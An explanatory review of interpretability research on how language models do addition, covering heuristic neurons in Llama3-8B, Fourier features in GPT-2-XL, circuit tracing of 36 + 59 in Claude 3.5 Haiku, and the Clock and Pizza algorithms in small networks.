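The researchers had 3,200 neurons to label for each operation, so they needed to automate the labelling. Suppose that *k* of the possible problems fit a certain rule. The program finds the *k* problems for which a neuron is most active and calculates what share of them fit the rule. For rules about the result, it first multiplies the activation by the logit that the neuron's vector gives to the right answer. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label. A neuron can have several labels. The program labelled 91 per cent of the neurons, and the researchers saw no clear pattern in the rest.

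A label is stronger evidence of what a neuron does for some rules than for others. A neuron that fired at random would score about 0.5 on a rule for even first operands, since about half of all sums have one, and that is not far below the threshold of 0.6. It would score about 0.08 on a rule for multiples of 13. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron does, and chose the threshold by estimating the number of false matches by hand. They acknowledge that they defined the types by looking for patterns that people can recognise, so the model's computation may be organised differently.

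The share of neurons that can be labelled depends heavily on which rules are tested. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, applied the same matching method to the 320 most important addition neurons in Llama3-8B, but tested only for a particular digit in the units, tens or hundreds place of the result. They could label only 66. They conclude that a neuron's strongest activations give an incomplete picture of what it does. But they didn't test for ranges, most remainders or any rule about an operand, so some of the other 254 neurons may follow untested rules.

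### How 158 wins

In the problem 226 − 68, a neuron in layer 24 fires because the result, 158, lies between 150 and 180. The problem also fits many other rules of the five types: both operands are even, the second ends in 8, and the result is even, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and has a 1 in the hundreds place and a 5 in the tens place.

A simplified calculation shows how the small logit increases from neurons that follow such rules add up to one winner. Take five of the rules about the result, and suppose that each adds one point to every number that fits it:

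| Rule | 158 | 153 | 168 | 157 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 150 to 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in the hundreds place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Of all the numbers from 0 to 999, only 158 gets five points. Seven numbers get four, and another 31 get three.

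Being first is not enough for a confident answer, however, because the other numbers share the remaining probability. If each point is worth 0.5 in the logit, 158 is still the most probable answer but has a probability of only 0.7 per cent. If six neurons follow each rule and each adds 0.5, a point is worth 3, and the probability of 158 rises to 69 per cent. With ten neurons for each rule it reaches 95 per cent. The rules are no more informative than before, but the gap between 158 and the near misses is wider. (How far a reasoner should trust such a total depends on how much the rules overlap.)

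Unlike in this sketch, the real model's neurons fire with different strengths, and their vectors don't raise all the matching numbers equally. Some neurons also raise numbers that don't match, like the division neuron in the earlier table, which raises 446 and 770.

### Removing the rules

If the heuristics produce the answer, removing the neurons for one heuristic should mainly reduce accuracy on the sums that fit it. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues took, for each heuristic, 100 correctly answered sums that fitted it and 100 that didn't, and set all the neurons with that label to zero. On average, accuracy on the sums that fitted fell from 95 per cent to about 66 per cent. It usually fell less on the others.

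A drop of 29 points leaves most of the answers intact. One reason is that the neurons for a rule don't always fire when they should. A neuron for even first operands might fire for most of them but not for 226, so removing it wouldn't affect 226 − 68. Also, each sum fits several rules, so the remaining rules can partly make up for a missing one. In the simplified calculation, 158 still scores highest without the rule for 150 to 180, because the tens and hundreds digits already place it in that range, but without the rule for even numbers it ties with 153.

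In a second experiment, the researchers started from the sum instead of the rule. They listed all the rules that a given sum fitted and ablated the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons whose labels didn't fit the sum. The difference appeared in all four models and was larger in the two Llama models. In Pythia, ablating 25 matching neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

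Du and colleagues independently confirmed that a small number of neurons is essential. When they set their 320 addition neurons in Llama3-8B to zero, accuracy on sums below 1,000 fell from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent. Setting 320 random neurons to zero left accuracy at 92.1 per cent, so the drop depended on which neurons were switched off.

As a stricter test, they then tried to change the answer in a specific way. To turn 136 into 137, for example, they set the 50 most important neurons for a final 6 to zero, and set the 50 most important neurons for a final 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. They ranked the neurons with a linear classifier that they had trained to read the digit from the activations. The intervention produced the intended last digit in 81.4 per cent of cases and the intended tens digit in 68.1 per cent. For the hundreds digit, it succeeded in only 39.0 per cent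 of cases, even with 100 neurons. In both Llama3.2-3B and Llama3-70B, the average success rate for the last digit was below 50 per cent.

The success rate also depended on which digit replaced which. Changing a final 0 worked 95.2 per cent of the time when the new digit was 2, 93.4 per cent when it was 9, and only 29.9 per cent when it was 4. On a circle of period 10, 9 is next to 0 and 4 is almost opposite, so Du and colleagues suspect a connection with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

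### Why the rules sometimes fail

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for why Llama3-8B still gets some sums wrong. Either too few neurons have rules that fit those sums, or enough neurons do but they give the right answer too little support. The researchers compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong.

The first explanation failed, because the sums that the model got wrong fitted the rules of more neurons, on average, than the sums it got right. The researchers then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the right answer, taking into account how strongly each one fired. This total was slightly higher for the sums that the model got right. So the rules seem to be there, but the neurons sometimes fire too weakly or have vectors that do little to raise the logit of the right answer.

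The evidence for this is thin. The difference was small and came from 100 sums. The total also covers only the right answer, but the model's choice depends on the gap between that answer and other possible answers. The neurons could support 158 as much as usual, and the model could still get the sum wrong because several of them supported 168 too much.

Du and colleagues provide some further evidence for the weak-support explanation. They took 388 sums in which Llama3-8B had got the last digit wrong, and corrected 213 of them by switching off neurons for the wrong digit and activating neurons for the right one. They had to specify the right digit, so this is not a way to make the model more accurate, but it shows that in many failed sums, the rest of the network would have produced the right digit if these neurons had behaved differently.

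### How the rules develop in training

A model could learn one method for arithmetic early in training and later replace it with another. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia-6.9B, because its developers have published copies from different points in its training. They compared the first copy with useful arithmetic ability, from step 23,000, with later copies at intervals of 10,000 steps, up to the final one at step 143,000.

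The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually during training. Across the stages measured, neurons that already had the same label as in the finished model accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution. The other heuristic neurons mattered less and gradually dropped out of use. Ablating 25 neurons per layer that already had their final label brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, including the earliest.

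From this, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model is unlikely to have had a separate, algorithm-based mechanism alongside the heuristics. The ablations show that the model depended on these neurons throughout training. But the finished Pythia gets only 30 per cent of additions right, so a more accurate model may learn differently. A neuron that responds to a simple pattern could also be one part of an organised procedure, so it is still unclear whether the neurons together amount to an algorithm.

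### Rules for single digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that many heuristics belong to larger groups of neurons, each handling one digit of the answer. They picked out neurons whose activations depend on the digits in one column, then swapped that group's activations between two sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group's activations from the second sum replace those from the first, the model should answer 573.

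In tests on Llama3-8B using additions without carrying, the model's top answer changed to exactly the intended number in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. These groups are large, covering on average about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5 per cent.

When Baeumel and colleagues inspected the highest-ranked neurons in each group, they found familiar heuristics in plausible groups. A neuron that responds to even results was in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999, all of which have 9 as their hundreds digit, was in the hundreds group. They describe this part of their work as small and exploratory.

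Baeumel and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per token. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that their conclusions might not hold for such models, because the four models they studied all have tokens for whole numbers. Just before Gemma writes the first digit of a three-digit answer, 70 to 90 per cent of the neurons in each late layer are sensitive to the hundreds digits of the operands. A smaller group is sensitive to the tens digits for a few layers, perhaps to detect a carry. Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons that were sensitive to the units digits. Which digits the neurons respond to therefore depends partly on how much of the answer the model has to write at once.

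### Symbols, words and code

Nearly all of this evidence comes from bare sums like "226 - 68 =", although people also give models sums in words or in code. An early result suggested that models process different forms partly with the same components. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 components of an MLP's output in GPT-J by their effect on the answer. Half of the top 400 for sums in numerals were also in the top 400 for sums in number words. The overlap with a task in which GPT-J only had to retrieve a number was 22 to 23 per cent, and chance would give about 10 per cent.

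Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this at the level of single neurons in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Accuracy varied widely with the form. Llama-3-8B got 75.4 per cent of multiplications right as symbols, 96.9 as code and 65.3 as word problems.

For each form and operation, they collected 200 problems that the model had answered correctly, used half to rank the neurons and kept the other half for testing. They used a fast approximation to activation patching to narrow each layer to 2,000 candidate neurons, then ranked those with full patching. The three rankings agreed most closely on the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Further down the rankings, the neurons were increasingly specific to one form.

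Naganna and colleagues then tested the neurons common to all three forms. When they fixed all the other neurons in the late layers at their average values, addition and subtraction reached nearly full faithfulness once they drew the shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division recovered more slowly. Ablating only the shared neurons caused a rapid loss in every form, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

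The shared neurons also tend to follow the same kinds of rule in each form, though less consistently than the paper's conclusions suggest. In Llama-3-8B, a neuron received exactly the same set of rule types in all three forms in 53.9 per cent of cases for addition and 20.1 per cent for multiplication. The average over the four operations was 30.6 per cent. This is well above chance, which would give about 5 per cent for addition. The measure is also strict, because one neuron can have several types and all of them must match. For any two forms, an average of 75 per cent of the types a neuron had in either form appeared in both. Most of the rules concern the result. For addition in symbols, the researchers assigned 596 labels for a remainder of the result and only 17 for a remainder of one operand.

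A model can solve a problem written in code and fail on the same problem in symbols, even though the two forms share neurons. In such cases, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 per cent of the multiplications. The results for division were less consistent. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

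The copied activations help, as expected, because they came from a run that had already found the answer. The test shows that the rest of the network can use them just as well when the sum is in symbols. The model therefore has the neurons it needs for sums in symbols, and the failure must arise before or within them, for instance because the operands reach them in a less usable form.

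## How do a rough size and a last digit make an exact answer?

If a whole number is in the nineties and ends in 5, it must be 95. Many of the neurons in Llama3-8B supply either a range that contains the answer or a remainder, such as the last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) first described how a language model combines the two.

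### Long and short waves in GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on addition problems such as "Put together 15 and 93". Neither operand was above 260, so every answer fitted in a single token. The model then correctly answered 99.74 per cent of sums that were not in this training.

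The researchers used the Logit Lens to read the model's provisional answer after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, that answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. If the model had been looking sums up in a table, we would expect the exact answer to appear all at once.

The researchers then examined what each layer added to the logits. For 15 + 93, which is 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and the MLP in layer 45 raised those of numbers ending in 8. Most of the MLPs also raised the logits of numbers close to 108. Nearly all the attention layers raised the logits of numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided, whatever their size.

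These patterns are the same kind of wave as the Fourier features in number embeddings, except that they vary across the possible answers. Both the MLPs and the attention layers had strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Whole numbers that are 5 apart fall at the same point of the wave with period 2.5, so its value also depends on the remainder after dividing by 5. Only the MLPs had strong waves with much longer periods, up to 520.

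A simplified calculation shows why a model needs both. Take four waves that all have a height of 1 and all peak at 108:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 107 or 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.9999 | 1.12 |
| 106 or 110 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.9997 | 1.50 |
| 98 or 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 3.99 |
| 368 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

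The short waves easily separate 108 from its neighbours, but not from 98 or 118. Only the long wave does that, and it is so flat near its peak that the difference is just 0.007. To be confident of 108, a model has to make its long waves much stronger or add some of intermediate length. If these waves are too weak, the model will tend to be wrong by exactly 10.

Zhou and colleagues also tested what GPT-2-XL could do with a single wave. With only the wave of period 2, its answer was correctly odd or even 99.59 per cent of the time. With only the wave of period 520, it gave the exact answer less than 4 per cent of the time, but its answers formed a bell curve around the right one.

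### Removing one kind of wave

The main experiment removed either the long waves or the short ones from the output of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. The dividing line was a period of about 10.4, so the wave of period 10 counted as short. GPT-2-XL's accuracy, normally 99.7 per cent, changed as follows:

| | Removed from attention | Removed from MLPs | Removed from both |
|---|---|---|---|
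| Long waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The wrong answers also changed as expected. Without the MLPs' long waves, the model still got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. It was off by less than 6 when it lacked the short waves from attention.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size and attention mainly fixes the remainder. The claim about size has good support, since accuracy hardly changed when attention lost its long waves. Attention's role in fixing the remainder is less certain, because the model still got 78 per cent of sums right without attention's short waves. Accuracy fell to 27 per cent only when the MLPs lost theirs as well, so the MLPs can evidently supply much of the remainder. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that the MLPs contain many neurons for remainders and that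 the important attention heads mostly copy the operands and the operator. The evidence that models use both size and remainders is therefore stronger than the evidence about which component supplies each.

### A model trained only on sums

A second GPT-2-XL learned the same additions from random weights, with no earlier training on text. It got 94.44 per cent of the answers right, and all its answers were within 2 of the right one. Neither its embeddings nor its logits had the strong short waves. It had learned to estimate the size very precisely, but it had no separate information about the last digit to correct small errors.

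The embeddings seem to account for much of the difference. GPT-2-small, a much smaller version of the model, got only 53.95 per cent of sums right after training from scratch. Zhou and colleagues then trained it again with fixed embeddings from its ordinary training on text and all other weights starting at random. It learned much faster and reached 100 per cent in each of five runs.

Fu and colleagues later found that networks trained only on addition, without any text, also learn remainders when the answer takes up several tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the answer always took up one token.

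Models that were not fine-tuned on addition make errors that fit the same account. When given four worked examples before each sum, 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were 73 per cent of those made by Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights. Both models also had the short waves in their logits. All of the errors made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, as were 87 per cent of those made by Google's PaLM-2. Zhou and colleagues could examine only the answers of these closed models, and a model that dropped a carry from the units column would also be wrong by 10.

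### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic have traced the two kinds of information through a single sum, "calc: 36+59=", in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its use on this sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) extends the study to other kinds of text in the same model.

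A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million artificial neurons they call features. Only about 235 features are active at a typical token, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the strongest connections as a graph.

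For 36 + 59, the graph contains one path for the size and another for the last digit:

| Stage | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The paths meet in features for sums that end in 95, and the model writes 95. The estimate of 92 is 3 too low, but 95 is still the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also found a third path of intermediate precision.

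They call the features in the middle row lookup-table features because each works like one entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs this extra stage because a feature adds a contribution from each operand and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a feature were active for every pair of digits whose sum is 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these two pairs use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so their combined totals are equal. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore also be above the threshold, although neither makes 5. A feature can't detect a sum in general directly from the operands, but it can do so by combining the outputs of several lookup-table features that each cover a few cases.

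Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing groups of features in the real model, giving each feature the negative of its normal activation. Reversing the features for an operand ending in 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 in the units column. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would give 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

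Two other interventions fit the graph. When the researchers reversed the features for an operand's approximate size, the estimate of the sum weakened but the last-digit path did not. When they reversed the lookup-table features for 6 and 9, the model spread its probability over a range of about 5 numbers. It could still estimate the size of the sum but could no longer identify the right number in that range.

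Ameisen and colleagues think this broadly agrees with the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues proposed, but they add that the heuristics build on one another, forming what they call a "Graph of Heuristics". The features also resemble Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, since some track size and others track remainders, but waves can't describe all of them. For example, one important feature responds to numbers that start with 95.

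### The same features outside sums

The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, when the model had to predict the minute a measurement would end. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted minute 45. The feature was also active in a table of costs that rose by roughly $9,000 a month, where $35,820 followed $26,880.

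Another case was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. Five features from the simple sums helped predict the year, along with others that carried information about when the journal began. When the researchers replaced the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should.

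Sometimes the sum is only an intermediate step. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9. But other features represent the multiplication that follows, and the two sets together lead the model to 27. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model works out that a text calls for addition or which numbers it should add.

### How the model explained its answer

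Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before. In the computation the researchers traced, the tens digit came from the estimate of the size, with no separate step for carrying a 1.

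Their explanation is that the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of column addition, and it learns to write similar ones. It learns to add through adjustments to its weights that make its predictions more accurate, and this process doesn't give it a description of the method it ends up with. This is a single conversation with one model, so it doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong, but it is a clear case of a model's account of its method being poor evidence about that method.

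### What the tracing leaves out

The graph only partly explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moves from one token to another but not why the model moves it. This may matter for addition, because Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the calculation of remainders to attention.

The transcoder also reproduces the MLPs' output imperfectly. The researchers make up the difference with "error nodes", which contribute to the answer but have no interpretation. Even where the transcoder gives the right output, it may compute it differently from the model. Interventions in the real model help check this, but predictions of their effects become much less accurate many layers after the intervention.

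People also had to label and group the features. Ameisen and colleagues say they first thought the feature for 6 plus 9 responded to any sum ending in 5, and saw their mistake only when they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They could check every sum because addition has so few possible inputs, but most tasks have too many. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

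*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, uses the method to examine how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The model has to write a later year, so any number above 11 is correct. The paper reports features that favour larger numbers, as expected, but also one that favours even numbers and one that favours multiples of 5, which the task doesn't require. Features for remainders can therefore be active when there is no exact answer to find, so their presence alone doesn't show that a model is using them to calculate one.

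### A newer model that writes one digit at a time

It is uncertain how far the wave account applies to newer models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, on additions and subtractions with results below 100. They trained a method to find 22 directions in the residual stream that control the answer. When they copied a vector's position along these directions from one sum to another, the model gave the first sum's answer to the second in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the sum was text or an image. The 11 directions most similar to Fourier waves produced only 23 per cent of this effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama3.1-8B.

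Gemma relies much less on clean waves, but it too usually seems to have both digits of an answer before it starts writing. In principle it could leave the units digit for later, because it writes each digit as a separate token. Juan and colleagues separated the part of the 22 directions that affects the digit the model is about to write from the part that doesn't. They then took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the latter part. The model still wrote the shared first digit, with an average probability of 0.965, but its second digit changed to match the other answer in 77.6 per cent of cases.

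### How many answers are left?

A short calculation shows when a size and a remainder are enough to determine the answer. Suppose a model knows that the answer is one of *w* consecutive whole numbers, and also knows its remainder after dividing by *m*. Any *m* consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with that remainder. The window of *w* numbers therefore contains about

*w* / *m*

candidates, or more exactly this figure rounded up or down. If *w* is no larger than *m*, two numbers in the window can't have the same remainder, so only the right answer is left. If *w* is larger than *m*, at least two numbers in the window share a remainder, and the model can't be sure of telling them apart.

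For 36 + 59, suppose the size path places the answer within 4 of 92. The window runs from 88 to 96, so *w* is 9. If the only other information is that the answer is odd, *m* is 2 and 89, 91, 93 and 95 all fit. If the last digit is available, *m* is 10 and only 95 fits. With a vaguer estimate, within 10 of 92, both 85 and 95 would fit. The real model's estimate seems precise enough, since its answers spread over only about 5 numbers when the researchers disrupted the last-digit path.

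A second remainder helps only if the first doesn't already determine it. The last digit determines whether a number is odd, so the remainder after dividing by 2 adds nothing. The remainder after dividing by 9 would be much more useful, since it would raise *m* from 10 to 90, but Llama-3-8B's embeddings barely contain it.

For longer numbers, the difficulty is that the window usually grows with the number. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to decide whether the sum of two numbers was greater than a third number. Its accuracy fell from 93 to 62 per cent as the third number became closer to the sum in proportion. This suggests that the estimate has a roughly constant percentage error, not a constant error in units. If the error is 1 per cent either way, the window grows tenfold with each extra digit:

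| Estimate | Window | Numbers in the window | Candidates if the last digit is known | Final digits needed to settle the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 396 to 404 | 9 | 1 at most | 1 |
| 4,000 | 3,960 to 4,040 | 81 | 8 or 9 | 2 |
| 40,000 | 39,600 to 40,400 | 801 | 80 or 81 | 3 |
| 400,000 | 396,000 to 404,000 | 8,001 | 800 or 801 | 4 |

At this precision, a last digit is enough for estimates below 500 but far from enough for a six-digit answer. Suppose the estimate is 537,000 and the last digit is 7. The window runs from 531,630 to 542,370 and contains 10,741 numbers, of which 1,074 end in 7. The first digit must be 5 and the second must be 3 or 4, but the third, fourth and fifth are still unknown. (The middle digits of products are open in much the same way.)

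To get such a sum right, a model needs more of the final digits or a much more precise estimate of the size. The features for sums ending in 95 show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can track two final digits at once, and Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama3-8B. Writing the answer in several tokens also divides the problem into smaller ones. If the first token holds three digits, an estimate of 537,000 leaves 12 possibilities, from 531 to 542. The last digit of that token would narrow these to one or two. But that digit is the thousands digit of the whole answer, so it can depend on a carry from the three digits the model hasn't written yet.

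Better information about the last digit alone should therefore help little with long sums. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that even when probes could read remainders more accurately from a model's internal vectors, the share of exactly correct answers collapsed as the numbers grew longer.

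## Is this an algorithm or a collection of shortcuts?

Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches 95 by combining a rough size with a last digit, which looks like a procedure when researchers draw it as a graph. In Llama3-8B, similar information comes from thousands of neurons, each with its own narrow pattern, which looks more like a pile of shortcuts. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add with a definite algorithm, the Clock. Nikankin and colleagues argue that models use a bag of heuristics and no single algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they don't disagree just because they looked at different models.

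### What would count as an algorithm?

An algorithm here means a fixed set of steps that a person could write down before seeing the numbers, and that gives the right answer for every input. It also works outside the range on which someone learned it, so a pupil who has practised column addition on three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A complete table of sums up to 300 is right for every pair in its range but has no entry for 301 + 2. An eight-digit pocket calculator follows fixed steps but can't add nine-digit numbers. A network can also follow fixed steps that give wrong answers to some sums. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit additions and traced its procedure, which can handle a simple carry but not one that runs through a long chain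 of columns. A second network, with a different random start and training method, learned essentially the same procedure with the same flaw.

Correct answers alone can't show which rule a system follows. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, a rule that gives *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5.

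Barman and colleagues therefore look at how accuracy changes as numbers get longer. They expect a system that has the rule to get gradually worse, because of limits like memory, and one that has only learned regularities in its training data to fail abruptly. The models they tested on addition were nearly perfect up to the length of the longest numbers in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed beyond that. Six remedies from the literature often extended the range, but accuracy still collapsed with all of them.

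This is good evidence that the models lack a procedure that works at any length, but it doesn't show that they have no procedure. As Barman and colleagues note, success on longer numbers depends strongly on how a network represents positions and how the data are formatted. A network could add columns correctly and still fail on a seventh column because it has never had to locate one. Researchers have to examine a network's internal computations to determine whether it has a procedure.

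### Small networks with a traceable procedure

The Clock comes from research on a much simpler task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a circle of 113 numbers, where 0 follows 112 and 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, which memorising the training pairs can't explain.

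The network's weights showed how it did this. It places each number on a circle, where every step covers the same angle *w*, and combines the two positions using the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The result is the position of *a* + *b* on the same circle. For every possible answer *c*, the network then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer. It does this on five circles with different angles and adds the values, because only the right answer scores highly on all five.

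Two tests support this account. A formula using only these five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits, and its predictions were slightly better than the network's own. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved performance, so the variation the formula leaves out is mostly noise.

A network can also solve the same task another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks often use a method they call the Pizza. The identities above require the network to multiply a quantity from *a* by a quantity from *b*. The Pizza starts instead from the point halfway between the two numbers' positions, which takes only addition:

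midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)]

The part in brackets contains half the angle of the sum, from which later steps can recover the whole angle. The factor in front is close to zero when *a* and *b* lie almost opposite each other, and the midpoint then carries hardly any information. A pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another, so a network can compensate by using several circles. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side. As they varied the networks' width and the strength of attention, the networks switched sharply between the Pizza and the Clock. Circles in a model's vectors are therefore not enough to show that it uses the Clock.

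The closest match to column addition comes from Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*. They trained fifteen two-layer transformers to add numbers of between 5 and 15 digits, with one token per digit. All fifteen learned the same procedure, which puts each column into one of three classes:

| Column sum | Does the column send a carry to the left? |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Yes |
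| 9 | Only if it receives one |
| 8 or less | No |

The network then works through the classes from right to left. In 44444 + 55556, the last column adds up to 10, so it certainly carries. Each of the other four adds up to 9 and passes the carry on, so the first digit of the answer is 1. This process also determines the carry into each column, so the network can write the remaining digits one at a time by adding each column's digits and its carry.

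Quirke and colleagues checked this by replacing the output of one component at a time with its average and recording which digits went wrong, and on what kind of sum. The five-digit network needs 36 components, counting each attention head or MLP separately at each token position. The researchers abandoned two earlier hypotheses about the procedure before arriving at this one, even though the network is tiny and only does addition.

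The one-layer network for five digits failed on 12,621 sums in a million. The two-layer networks for 5 to 13 digits failed on no more than 3, while those for 14 and 15 digits failed on 199 and 10. The two-layer networks use fixed steps, as an algorithm must, and are right on almost every input. However, Quirke and colleagues helped them by making long chains of carries much more common in training than they would be by chance. They also trained a separate network for each length, so the results don't show that any network can add numbers longer than those it was trained on.

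### The Clock in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J, which learned arithmetic only as a by-product of predicting text, applies the Clock to its helix of four circles and a line. Applied to 36 + 59, the two identities give:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | The sum is odd |
| 5 | (0.31, 0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (1, 0) | It is a multiple of 5 |
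| 10 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.81, −0.59) | (−1, 0) | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | (−0.64, 0.77) | (−0.84, −0.54) | (0.95, −0.31) | It ends in 95 |

On the circle of period 10, for example, the new cosine is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which rounds to −1. As angles, 6/10 of a turn plus 9/10 of a turn is one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. The line distinguishes 95 from 195. No step in this calculation carries a 1, because the circles wrap around.

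In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two operands' helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. To test the middle step, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector at the last token with one computed from the sum using their nine-term formula. In some layers, this preserved more of the effect on the answer than using the 27 directions along which the vectors vary most.

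They then examined single neurons. GPT-J still completed 80 per cent of the prompts when they kept only 4,587 neurons, about 1 per cent of the total, and fixed the rest at their averages. They described the input to each of these neurons with a formula made of a line and four waves for each of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. When they replaced the real inputs with the formula's values, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real ones.

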